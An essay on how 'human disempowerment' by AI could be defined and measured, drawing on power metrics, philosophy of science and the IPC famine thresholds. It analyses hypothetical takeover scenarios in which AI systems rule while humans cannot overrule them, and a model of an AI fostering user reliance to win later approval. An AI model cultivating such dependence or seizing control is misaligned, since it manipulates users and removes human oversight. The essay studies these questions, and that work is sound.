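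In Oberman's simplest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task that she values, worth 1, and an easy one worth 0. If she follows an AI's advice 80% of the time, she can guarantee an average of only 0.2 per round, because the AI could always recommend the easy task. Oberman calls this reliance on the worst case "a normative commitment" and connects it to Pettit's view that people are unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill.

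Suppose the AI actually recommends the hard task every time. She still gets 1 per round, as she would have alone. Oberman's overall index of disempowerment counts such benevolence in the AI's favour, so it would be zero, even though the value she can guarantee has fallen by 80%. The political scientist could quote the fall in the guarantee and the economist could quote the index, although both numbers come from the same model and describe the same events.

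The model also shows why an AI might encourage reliance without wanting power. Oberman assumes that the AI earns approval from the user, and that users who rely on it more approve of it more. Encouraging reliance then lowers approval a little now and raises it later. With one set of numbers, this first becomes worthwhile in sessions of 16 rounds. If the sessions never end, the AI's best strategy with the same numbers is to encourage reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. The model is simplified, so researchers would need data on real users to find out whether reliance grows in this way. Such data would not settle whether to judge the person's power by the worst case.

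Oberman defines one comparison that doesn't require deciding which goals matter. One situation gives a person at least as much power as another if she could do at least as well in it whatever her goals were. But many situations can't be ranked this way. His example is a rich person who cannot leave the house and a poor person who can travel, each of whom has an advantage the other lacks. Saying which of them has more power requires further information, such as what the person wants.

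The comparison is also inconclusive in the comfortable case, because people there have gained some abilities and lost others. It would be conclusive if AI systems had taken control and also left people less able to achieve every other goal, but the two observers could probably agree about that case without a formula.

### Adding up power across people

A measure of humanity's power also has to combine the power of different people. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, do this to design AI systems that would increase human power and share it fairly. They start by measuring each person's power. For each goal a person might have, they estimate the probability that she would achieve it if she tried. They square these probabilities, add them up and take the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can choose among four goals and is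 sure to achieve whichever she chooses has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power.

They recommend squaring the probabilities partly because it rewards reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes, is worth 0 bits, because the four squared probabilities are ¼ each and add up to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero. This seems sensible for private choices but has a strange effect on voting.

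Suppose two parties are equally likely to win an election, and a single voter has practically no influence on the result. Whichever party she wants, her chance of getting it is about 50%. The squares of these two chances add up to about ½, so her power over who governs is about −1 bit. If an AI system then abolishes elections and always follows the first party's programme, one goal becomes certain and the other impossible. The squares now add up to 1, and her power rises to zero. By this measure, she has gained about one bit of power even though she lost her vote, because the future has become more predictable.

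A later paper, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026), suggests a way around this. Its main analysis assumes that aggregate power depends only on the power of individuals, but a footnote mentions that one could also measure the power of groups. Before the AI takes over, the electorate as a whole can choose either party, so it has 1 bit of power. Afterwards it has none. The group measure therefore shows a loss, while the individual measure shows a small gain. The economist and the political scientist would again each have a formula that supports their view.

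Even if everyone agreed to consider only individuals, they would still have to decide how to combine those individuals' power. Suppose three people each have 10 units of power, and then an AI system that obeys only one of them changes this to 1, 1 and 40. The table shows four ways of calculating the total. The last is Heitzig and Potham's 2026 formula, −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), which treats the units as bits. The sum is over people, I is each person's power, and ξ (here 1) sets how much weight the formula gives to the weakest.

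| Way of combining the three figures | Before (10, 10, 10) | After (1, 1, 40) | Has human power risen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 30 | 42 | Yes |
| Minimum | 10 | 1 | No |
| Sum of logarithms to base 2 | 10.0 | 5.3 | No |
| Heitzig and Potham's formula | 8.4 | 0.0 | No |

The choice of units also matters. If the original figures count the goals each person can achieve, their logarithms are in bits, and the total falls from 10.0 to 5.3 bits. If the original figures are already in bits, the total rises from 30 to 42. More data on the three people could make the figures more accurate, but would not show which total is humanity's power.

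Heitzig and Potham derive their formula from explicit requirements. For example, moving power from a stronger person to a weaker one, without reversing their positions, must increase the total, and adding an all-powerful person must leave the total unchanged. They say they want strong protection for the weakest because disempowerment is their main worry, and they call ξ and similar settings "normative parameters". Suppose everyone has 1 bit of power, and one person loses hers. If ξ is 1, no gain by one other person, however large, can make up for this loss. If ξ is 3, no gains by seven others can make up for it, and if ξ is 10, no gains by 1,023 others can.

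This caution makes sense in an objective for a powerful AI system. The formula would be less suitable as a neutral test of whether humanity had been disempowered, because it is deliberately more sensitive to losses among the weak than to gains among the strong. It also gives odd results when the population changes. Adding anyone who is less than all-powerful lowers the total, so if the population doubled and everyone had as much power as before, humanity would lose 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that applying the formula on a large scale is likely to raise questions of population ethics and of who counts as human.

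Giving people equal weight is a value judgement too, although a popular one. Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 worlds where serving only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. But the user achieved fewer goals. The researchers say there is "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". A nurse's robot that blocks a patient's way should perhaps give the patient more weight than the nurse, but no simulation could establish how much more.

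### Human shares of income, decisions and culture

The comfortable case is about a whole society, so society-wide statistics might seem more relevant than chats or grid worlds. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of income, decisions and cultural production that remains human. To calculate these shares, statisticians must first decide what counts as human income or a human decision.

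In a hypothetical economy, people earn 10% of all income as wages, and companies run entirely by AI systems earn the other 90% as profit. Human pension funds own all the companies. AI fund managers pay out a third of the profit as pensions and decide for themselves how to reinvest the rest. The human share of income is 10% if it includes only income from human work, 40% if it includes all income that humans can choose how to spend, and 100% if it includes all income that belongs to humans. An economist might prefer the 100% figure because the owners are rich. A political scientist would probably prefer the 40% figure because the reinvested money shapes the future economy.

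Decisions are harder to count. Suppose an AI system at a bank approves a million card payments in a day, worth $30 million in total, and the human directors approve one merger worth $3 billion. Humans made about one in a million of the decisions, but 99% by value. Weighting decisions by money reflects the size of the merger, but it would give little weight to a government's AI system deciding whether to cancel an election, since little money is at stake and cancelling might even save some.

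Culture is also hard to measure because people and AI systems produce some work jointly. Sharma and colleagues note that members of the UK's House of Commons appear to use AI assistants to help write speeches. They also cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model changed the opinions in people's texts. If every speech delivered by a human counts as human, the human share of political speech could remain at 100% while AI systems influenced most of what politicians said. Counting every AI-assisted speech as artificial would include speeches in which the AI system only corrected the spelling.

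Even if statisticians agreed on all these definitions, they would still need a threshold for disempowerment. Engines and motors now do nearly all the world's mechanical work, but few people find this alarming, because humans still decide what the machines are for. A threshold of 50% would be easy to remember, but nothing in particular has to happen when the human share of decisions falls from 51% to 49%.

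A more promising threshold is the point after which people could no longer reverse the decline. Researchers could help locate it by testing whether human staff can still run a hospital or a power grid without AI, and whether strikes still win concessions. Testing a whole society would be much harder, since the only conclusive experiment would be to try to take back control. The economist could also accept that a decline was irreversible but still deny that it had disempowered anyone, as she does in the comfortable case.

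When governments measure poverty, they deal with a similar problem by adopting a convention. The European Union's statisticians count people as at risk of poverty if their household income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the national median. People who would draw the line elsewhere can still use the underlying figures to see whether the poor are falling further behind. A statistics office could likewise publish the share of income that goes to humans and the share of decisions they make, and people who disagree about when to call humanity disempowered could still use those figures.

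If a law or treaty depended on the threshold, someone with the authority to do so would have to set it, such as a parliament or the voters in a referendum. Oberman points out that an institution that limits AI influence is made up of people who use AI. If voters in 2050 relied on AI advice about where to set the threshold, their answer would partly reflect the influence they were trying to limit. That is a reason to set it early, although voters in 2026 would then be deciding for people who might care about different things.

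## Can a resolution criterion be value-neutral?

A resolution criterion can depend on value judgements even if it contains no word like "bad" or "illegitimate". Suppose a forecasting platform adopts this one in 2026: "Humanity is disempowered if, at the end of 2075, AI systems make at least 90% of public decisions worth over $1 billion, and no human institution can overrule them." Values can enter when its author chooses what to observe and where to set the threshold, and when a judge classifies a case and decides how much evidence is enough. If a parliament set the threshold, whoever wrote and applied the rest of the rule would still make the other value judgements.

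The author chose to observe public decisions, though the economist would have preferred to ask whether people can choose their own work, home and spouse. This kind of choice limits what anyone can find later. The philosopher of science Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?* (2018), gives the example of psychologists who measure well-being by asking people how satisfied they are, and so can never discover somebody who complains constantly but is doing well. Similarly, nobody who measures power by income can discover that humanity is rich but powerless.

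The 90% threshold is also a choice, since 60% would give an earlier warning but more false alarms. Even with a fixed threshold, some cases will be hard to classify. For example, a finance minister might read a two-page summary of a budget that an AI system drafted, then sign the budget. A judge who thinks a decision belongs to whoever takes responsibility for it will count this one as human, while a judge who thinks it belongs to whoever worked out the options will count it as the system's. They could still disagree even if they knew exactly how long the minister spent reading.

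Finally, the judge has to find out whether any human institution could overrule the systems, which nobody can observe directly unless an institution tries. If engineers think an attempt would probably fail, the judge must decide whether that is enough to conclude that no institution could overrule them.

### How sure is sure enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to make value judgements because their job includes accepting and rejecting hypotheses. No evidence ever proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

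Decision theory makes the argument more precise. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, F the loss from a false alarm (ruling "yes" when the claim is false) and M the loss from a miss (ruling "no" when it is true). The expected loss from ruling "yes" is (1 − p)F, and the expected loss from ruling "no" is pM. Ruling "yes" therefore has the lower expected loss when p is greater than F/(F + M).

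Suppose a treaty requires governments to restrict AI in their power grids once inspectors find that human staff could no longer run the grids alone. The inspectors think there is a 70% chance that this is the case. Two officials who have read the same reports and agree on what the treaty's words mean could still disagree about whether the condition is met. One thinks a needless restriction would be four times as bad as a missed warning, so she needs a probability above 80% and rules "no". The other rules "yes" because he thinks a missed warning would be four times as bad as a needless restriction, which lowers his threshold to 20%.

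Rudner expected critics to say that scientists should only report how probable a hypothesis is, and leave it to others to act. He replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, rejected this reply. He imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor deciding whether to inoculate a child needs more confidence that the batch is safe than a vet deciding whether to inoculate a pet monkey, so a scientist who simply accepts that it is safe cannot serve both. Jeffrey thought she should give them the probability and let each decide. He thought scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. He admitted that this was a strange picture of science, since physics textbooks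 list laws without saying how probable they are.

Forecasters already report probabilities, as Jeffrey recommends. The judge who resolves their question usually can't, because an ordinary Brier score needs an outcome of 0 or 1. A platform could let the judge report a probability, such as 70%, and use it to weight the two possible penalties. A forecast of 30% would then get a penalty of 0.7 × 0.49 + 0.3 × 0.09, or 0.37. That seems a good solution for a tournament, but a government considering a ban still has to decide whether to impose it.

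Advisers to governments may have less room to avoid value judgements than Jeffrey hoped. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* (2012), accepts that critics found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case rests on how these scientists have to report their results. For example, an adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" may have an estimate that fits neither well, and then has to consider which mistake would do more harm.

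In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas extends the argument to decisions that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. She describes a study of whether dioxin, a toxic pollutant, causes cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and counted different numbers of tumours. Seven experts made the last count, at the request of the paper industry. They had a new classification system that was supposed to make things clearer, but still disagreed about some slides and settled those by majority vote.

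A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, which may lead to weak regulation and harm public health, while one who calls them all cancerous will raise some false alarms, which may impose needless costs on industry. Douglas argues that scientists who can foresee such consequences ought to weigh them. If they don't, nobody else will, because politicians see only the final count. Hiding which rats had received dioxin would normally help keep such considerations out, but here the pathologists could recognise the higher doses from other liver damage.

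Rudner's and Douglas's argument has limits. Douglas insists that wanting a hypothesis to be true is never a reason to believe it, and that the consequences of an error hardly matter when an error is very unlikely. If AI systems had publicly defeated ten serious attempts to overrule them, both officials would reach the same verdict. A platform can also fix the standard of proof in advance, for instance at "more likely than not". That standard treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. This is reasonable when forecasters can only lose a few points in a tournament, but much less so when the ruling triggers a treaty.

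### The case for neutral definitions

The political theorist Felix Oppenheim accepted that people use political words to praise and condemn, but he thought scholars could define them descriptively, in ways that people of any political persuasion could use. In *Dimensions of Freedom* (1961) and *Political Concepts* (1981), he defined freedom, power and several other concepts this way. Roughly, on his account, one party makes another unfree to do something by making it impossible or punishable. A law against theft therefore makes people unfree to steal. Conservatives and socialists can agree on that and still disagree about whether the law is good.

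Oppenheim's approach works well on parts of the comfortable case. The AI systems would stop any human institution that tried to set a binding tax rate, so by his definition they make humans unfree to set taxes. The economist can accept this without conceding anything, because it doesn't imply that anyone has a complaint. Oppenheim was willing to depart from ordinary usage to get definitions like this, and people who find "unfree to steal" odd can use another phrase.

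Ian Carter, a political philosopher who also defends this kind of analysis, argued in 2015 that both its supporters and its critics had conflated several ideas, including value-freeness and value-neutrality. The table shows that some criteria for disempowerment have one of these two properties without the other. "Neutral" here means neutral between the economist and the political scientist.

| Humanity is disempowered if... | Value-free? | Neutral? |
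|---|---|---|
| no human institution can overrule AI systems on taxes, energy or the armed forces | Yes | No, it favours the political scientist |
| the median adult has a lower real income and a shorter life than in 2026 | Yes | No, it favours the economist |
| humans have lost the powers that matter most | No | Yes |
| AI systems have robbed humans of their rightful place as rulers | No | No |
| a specified group of humans cannot do a specified thing because of AI systems | Yes | Yes, until somebody fills in the blanks |

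Both observers can accept the criterion about the powers that matter most, each with a different list of powers in mind. That makes the criterion neutral, but it also means no judge could apply it. A clerk could apply the criterion about overruling AI systems or the one about income, but one observer will always object.

The criterion with blanks follows the philosopher Gerald MacCallum's analysis of freedom. In *Grounding Equal Freedom*, an interview with Costella (2021), Carter explains that for MacCallum every claim about freedom relates an agent, a constraint and something the agent might do or become. Rival theories of freedom fill in these three places differently. Carter calls the neutrality of this analysis "metatheoretical", because the analysis doesn't favour one theory over another. He contrasts it with the neutrality of John Rawls's theory of justice, which takes a definite position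 on justice but tries not to favour any particular religion or idea of the good life.

Another advantage of value-free definitions is that they let researchers test how freedom or power relates to other things people value. Carter says in his interview that liberals usually treat freedom as a standard of its own and do not define it through other valuable things such as well-being. If the economist defined power as wealth, people in the comfortable case would be powerful by definition, and no evidence could show otherwise. If she defines it as the ability to do certain things, researchers can investigate whether richer people are more able to do them.

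Critics doubt that a criterion can stay value-neutral for long. In *The Terms of Political Discourse*, the political theorist William Connolly argued that people group certain facts under one political concept because doing so serves a moral purpose. This resembles McDowell's argument about words such as "cruel". In *Neutrality in Political Science*, the philosopher Charles Taylor questions whether political scientists can keep facts and values separate. He argues that a theory of how politics works tends to support some values over others, because it implies what people need and which goals they could achieve. An analyst who believes that people mostly want security will see parliaments mainly as a means of providing it, and will probably measure security.

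These objections count heavily against a single neutral criterion for disempowerment as a whole. They are much weaker against Oppenheim's particular claims, such as the claim that humans are unfree to set taxes, because a biased reason for investigating something doesn't make the finding false. Neutrality is also relative to a set of views. Both observers would say that humans were disempowered if AI systems ruled them and kept them in poverty, so several criteria would be neutral between the observers in that case. The comfortable case is difficult because humans have what one observer cares about but lack what the other cares about.

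### Objectivity without neutrality

Alexandrova thinks scientists should stop trying to remove such values and learn to handle them properly. She calls an empirical claim "mixed" if it reports a cause or a correlation and defining at least one of its variables requires a value judgement. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". "Reliance on AI advice disempowers voters" would also be mixed.

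A traditional way to remove the value judgement from a mixed claim relies on the philosopher Ernest Nagel's distinction between endorsing a standard and estimating how far something meets it. On this approach, a psychologist would say only that *if* well-being is a favourable balance of emotions, then long commutes reduce it. Alexandrova replies that someone still has to choose which definition of well-being to study. Scientists can't simply adopt the definition of the community they are studying, because its members disagree, and there are too many definitions to study them all, including well-being as knowledge of God and as a state of meditation.

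Scientists could not simply leave the choice to philosophers or voters either, because the value judgements recur throughout the research, for example in deciding which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Scientists also learn things that ought to affect such judgements. Psychologists came to see attachment to a parent as crucial to children's well-being partly because they knew what happened to orphans in institutions. Similarly, an engineer who had watched a hospital's staff forget how to work without AI might be able to teach both observers something about which powers matter.

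Alexandrova worries about two dangers. Scientists may impose values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they are making value judgements at all. As an example of inattention, she recalls a British Treasury economist who told a civil servant that cost-benefit analysis "is what evaluation means". She proposes three rules for guarding against these dangers:

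- Scientists should state the value judgements behind their measures and acknowledge the alternatives.
- They should check whether the finding holds whichever of the disputed values they adopt. If it does, they can stop there.
- If it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned, including scholars, those who collect the data, policymakers and a representative sample of those whom the policy will affect.

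The check sometimes fails even for ordinary questions. Alexandrova cites a 2010 study by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton, which found that a high income improves how people rate their lives but not how they feel from day to day. Whether economic growth promotes well-being therefore depends on the measure. As an example of consultation, she describes how the UK's Office for National Statistics asked the public between 2010 and 2012 what a measure of national well-being should include. Its final list was long and combined feelings, such as happiness, with facts, such as life expectancy. She would go further and bring groups of citizens together with experts to deliberate and vote. She admits that this would be expensive and difficult and might not work.

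A claim that passes these tests has what she calls procedural objectivity. It isn't neutral, but people have reason to trust it because its values survived open criticism. Procedural objectivity is a more realistic aim than neutrality, though the procedure would be hard to apply to disempowerment. A criterion for 2075 concerns nearly everyone alive and many people not yet born. The statisticians also reduced disagreement by adding items to their list, whereas a judge who must rule "yes" or "no" cannot satisfy both observers.

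### Famine by numbers

Aid agencies have had to turn another terrible word into a rule. In 2004, the researchers Paul Howe and Stephen Devereux complained that, without an agreed definition, governments and donors could argue about whether a famine was happening while people died. They proposed scales of severity based on death rates and malnutrition. In the same year, a United Nations food-security unit in Somalia began to develop what became the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). A partnership of UN agencies, aid organisations and other bodies now runs it and agrees its technical standards. Under the thresholds that applied in 2025, an area is in famine if all of the following are true:

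- at least 20% of households face an extreme lack of food;
- at least 30% of young children are acutely malnourished, judged by their weight for their height;
- at least two people in every 10,000, or four in every 10,000 children under five, die each day from starvation or from malnutrition combined with disease.

The thresholds for famine are conventions. On Howe and Devereux's scale, famine begins at one death per 10,000 people a day, half the rate used by the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC). Because the IPC uses rates, it can classify a small district as in famine while far more people die in a large region just below the thresholds. Researchers in London estimated that drought caused 43,000 extra deaths in Somalia in 2022, but the IPC did not classify any part of the country as in famine that year.

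On 22 August 2025, the IPC announced that there was famine in Gaza Governorate, the area around Gaza City. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the report a lie. Israeli officials said that the IPC had accepted malnutrition in 15% of children when its own threshold was 30%, and that it had used selective data, some of it from bodies run by Hamas. They also said that the recorded deaths were far below the required rate, which would be 200 a day in an area of a million people.

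The IPC replied that it had not changed its rules. The 15% threshold had been in its published guidance for years and applies to a different measurement, the circumference of a child's upper arm, which health workers can take with a tape when they can't weigh and measure children properly. The IPC's review committee accepted that the recorded deaths were too few, but said the system for recording them had collapsed and many people were dying at home. The rules allow the IPC to classify a famine on "reasonable evidence" if two thresholds have clearly been passed and analysts judge from other evidence that the third probably has been too.

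The numerical thresholds settled a good deal. Both sides argued about arm measurements and death rates, and Israel's main complaint was that the IPC had departed from its own thresholds, not that famine meant something else. Researchers can study how well a 15% malnutrition rate by arm circumference matches a 30% rate by weight and height. The same thresholds let the IPC report in December 2025, after a ceasefire, that no part of Gaza was still in famine.

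The thresholds did not settle how much evidence of deaths was enough, which is Rudner's question. Analysts who wait for a reliable count may let thousands of people die, but announcing a famine that isn't happening damages the credibility of the next warning and wrongly accuses those in charge. The thresholds also don't cover who caused the hunger or whether anyone intended it, which was much of what the two sides were really arguing about.

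Disempowerment would be harder to define than famine, because people who disagree about famine thresholds all want to prevent starvation. That shared purpose makes a somewhat arbitrary number tolerable, as it does with airlines' limits on bank angles. Nobody thinks a high enough income would make it acceptable for 30% of children to be starving, but the economist thinks a good enough life can make up for the loss of binding votes.

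The 1992 climate treaty is a closer parallel. It commits countries to preventing "dangerous" human interference with the climate, without defining the word. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses the science for governments, said in 2001 that scientists could supply evidence but that deciding what counted as dangerous was a value judgement. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments compromised on keeping warming well below 2°C and trying to limit it to 1.5°C. Small island states had pressed for the lower figure because the higher one threatened their survival. "Dangerous" meant something different to a country that might disappear than to one that could build sea walls, and more accurate sea-level forecasts would not have removed that difference.

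### Four remedies for the comfortable case

Anyone resolving a claim about disempowerment can use one of four practical remedies. The table shows how each would handle the comfortable case and who would make the value judgement.

| Remedy | Result in the comfortable case | Who makes the value judgement? |
|---|---|---|
| One published criterion | "Yes" or "no", depending on the criterion | The author, in advance |
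| Several criteria, reported side by side | "Yes" on some and "no" on others | The reader, from the author's list |
| A panel of judges with opposed values | A split vote | The judges, and whoever appoints them |
| Component facts, without the word | No verdict on disempowerment | The reader, though the author chooses the facts |

A single published criterion is the easiest to use. Under the rule about billion-dollar decisions, the comfortable case would count as disempowerment, and forecasters would know this before they started. The economist would lose, but she could choose not to take part. The main drawback is that a precise rule may not measure what people want to know. The 2023 collaboration between sceptical and concerned forecasters got a workable criterion by leaving out most of what one critic feared from an AI takeover. A rule that covers fifty years may also become outdated.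 If people in 2075 governed themselves through a new institution that didn't make decisions one at a time, counting decisions would be pointless, but the judge would still have to do it.

A platform could report several criteria side by side instead of choosing one. It could ask separately whether humans can overrule AI systems, whether their votes bind anyone, and whether they can choose how to live. In the comfortable case the answers would be "no", "no" and "yes". If AI systems had also taken away people's private choices, all three answers would be "no", and the verdict would pass Alexandrova's check for disagreement about values. The drawbacks are that campaigners can quote whichever answer suits them and that somebody has to choose the questions. Readers may also treat the answers as votes, in which case an author could turn a 2–1 result into 4–1 by adding two more questions about parliaments,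 without any new evidence.

If a panel of five judges who think like the economist and five who think like the political scientist unanimously said that humanity was disempowered, it would be hard to dismiss the verdict as a product of one side's values. But they would split five to five on the comfortable case. An eleventh judge would break the tie, but a forecaster who was certain the comfortable case would happen would then only be predicting that judge's opinions. The platform could instead require eight votes out of ten for a "yes", but this would favour the economist, because a split would always count as "no". If it annulled the question whenever the panel split, it would never score the forecasts people most wanted to argue about. Douglas's pathologists also show that a panel may have to vote even when its members are trying to classify the same slides by the same rules.

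The most honest remedy for a forecaster is to drop the word "disempowerment". The platform would instead ask whether any elected body's decisions bind AI systems, whether human staff can run the power grid alone, and what the median income is. Both observers would give the same answers in the comfortable case. But a minister who had asked whether AI would disempower humanity could fairly object that these forecasts don't answer her question.

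She also couldn't work out the answer from the separate forecasts. Suppose there is a 40% chance that votes will not be binding in 2075 and a 30% chance that humans will be unable to run the grid. The chance that both will be true could be anything from 0% to 30%, and the chance that at least one will be true could be anything from 40% to 70%. Forecasters would have to give a probability for each combination, which means four probabilities for two yes-or-no facts and 1,024 for ten.

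I would combine two of these remedies for a forecasting platform. The platform could ask about a few component facts and their most important combinations, then publish the total probability under the economist's definition and under the political scientist's. The minister would get two numbers and an explanation of why they differ. If they were far apart, she would know she had to decide what she cared about before she could use either.

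A treaty can't work like this, because inspectors need to know when to act. Its drafters would have to choose one criterion and a standard of proof, as the aid agencies did for famine. They should expect any government embarrassed by the criterion to attack the measurements, the standard of proof and the people who applied it.
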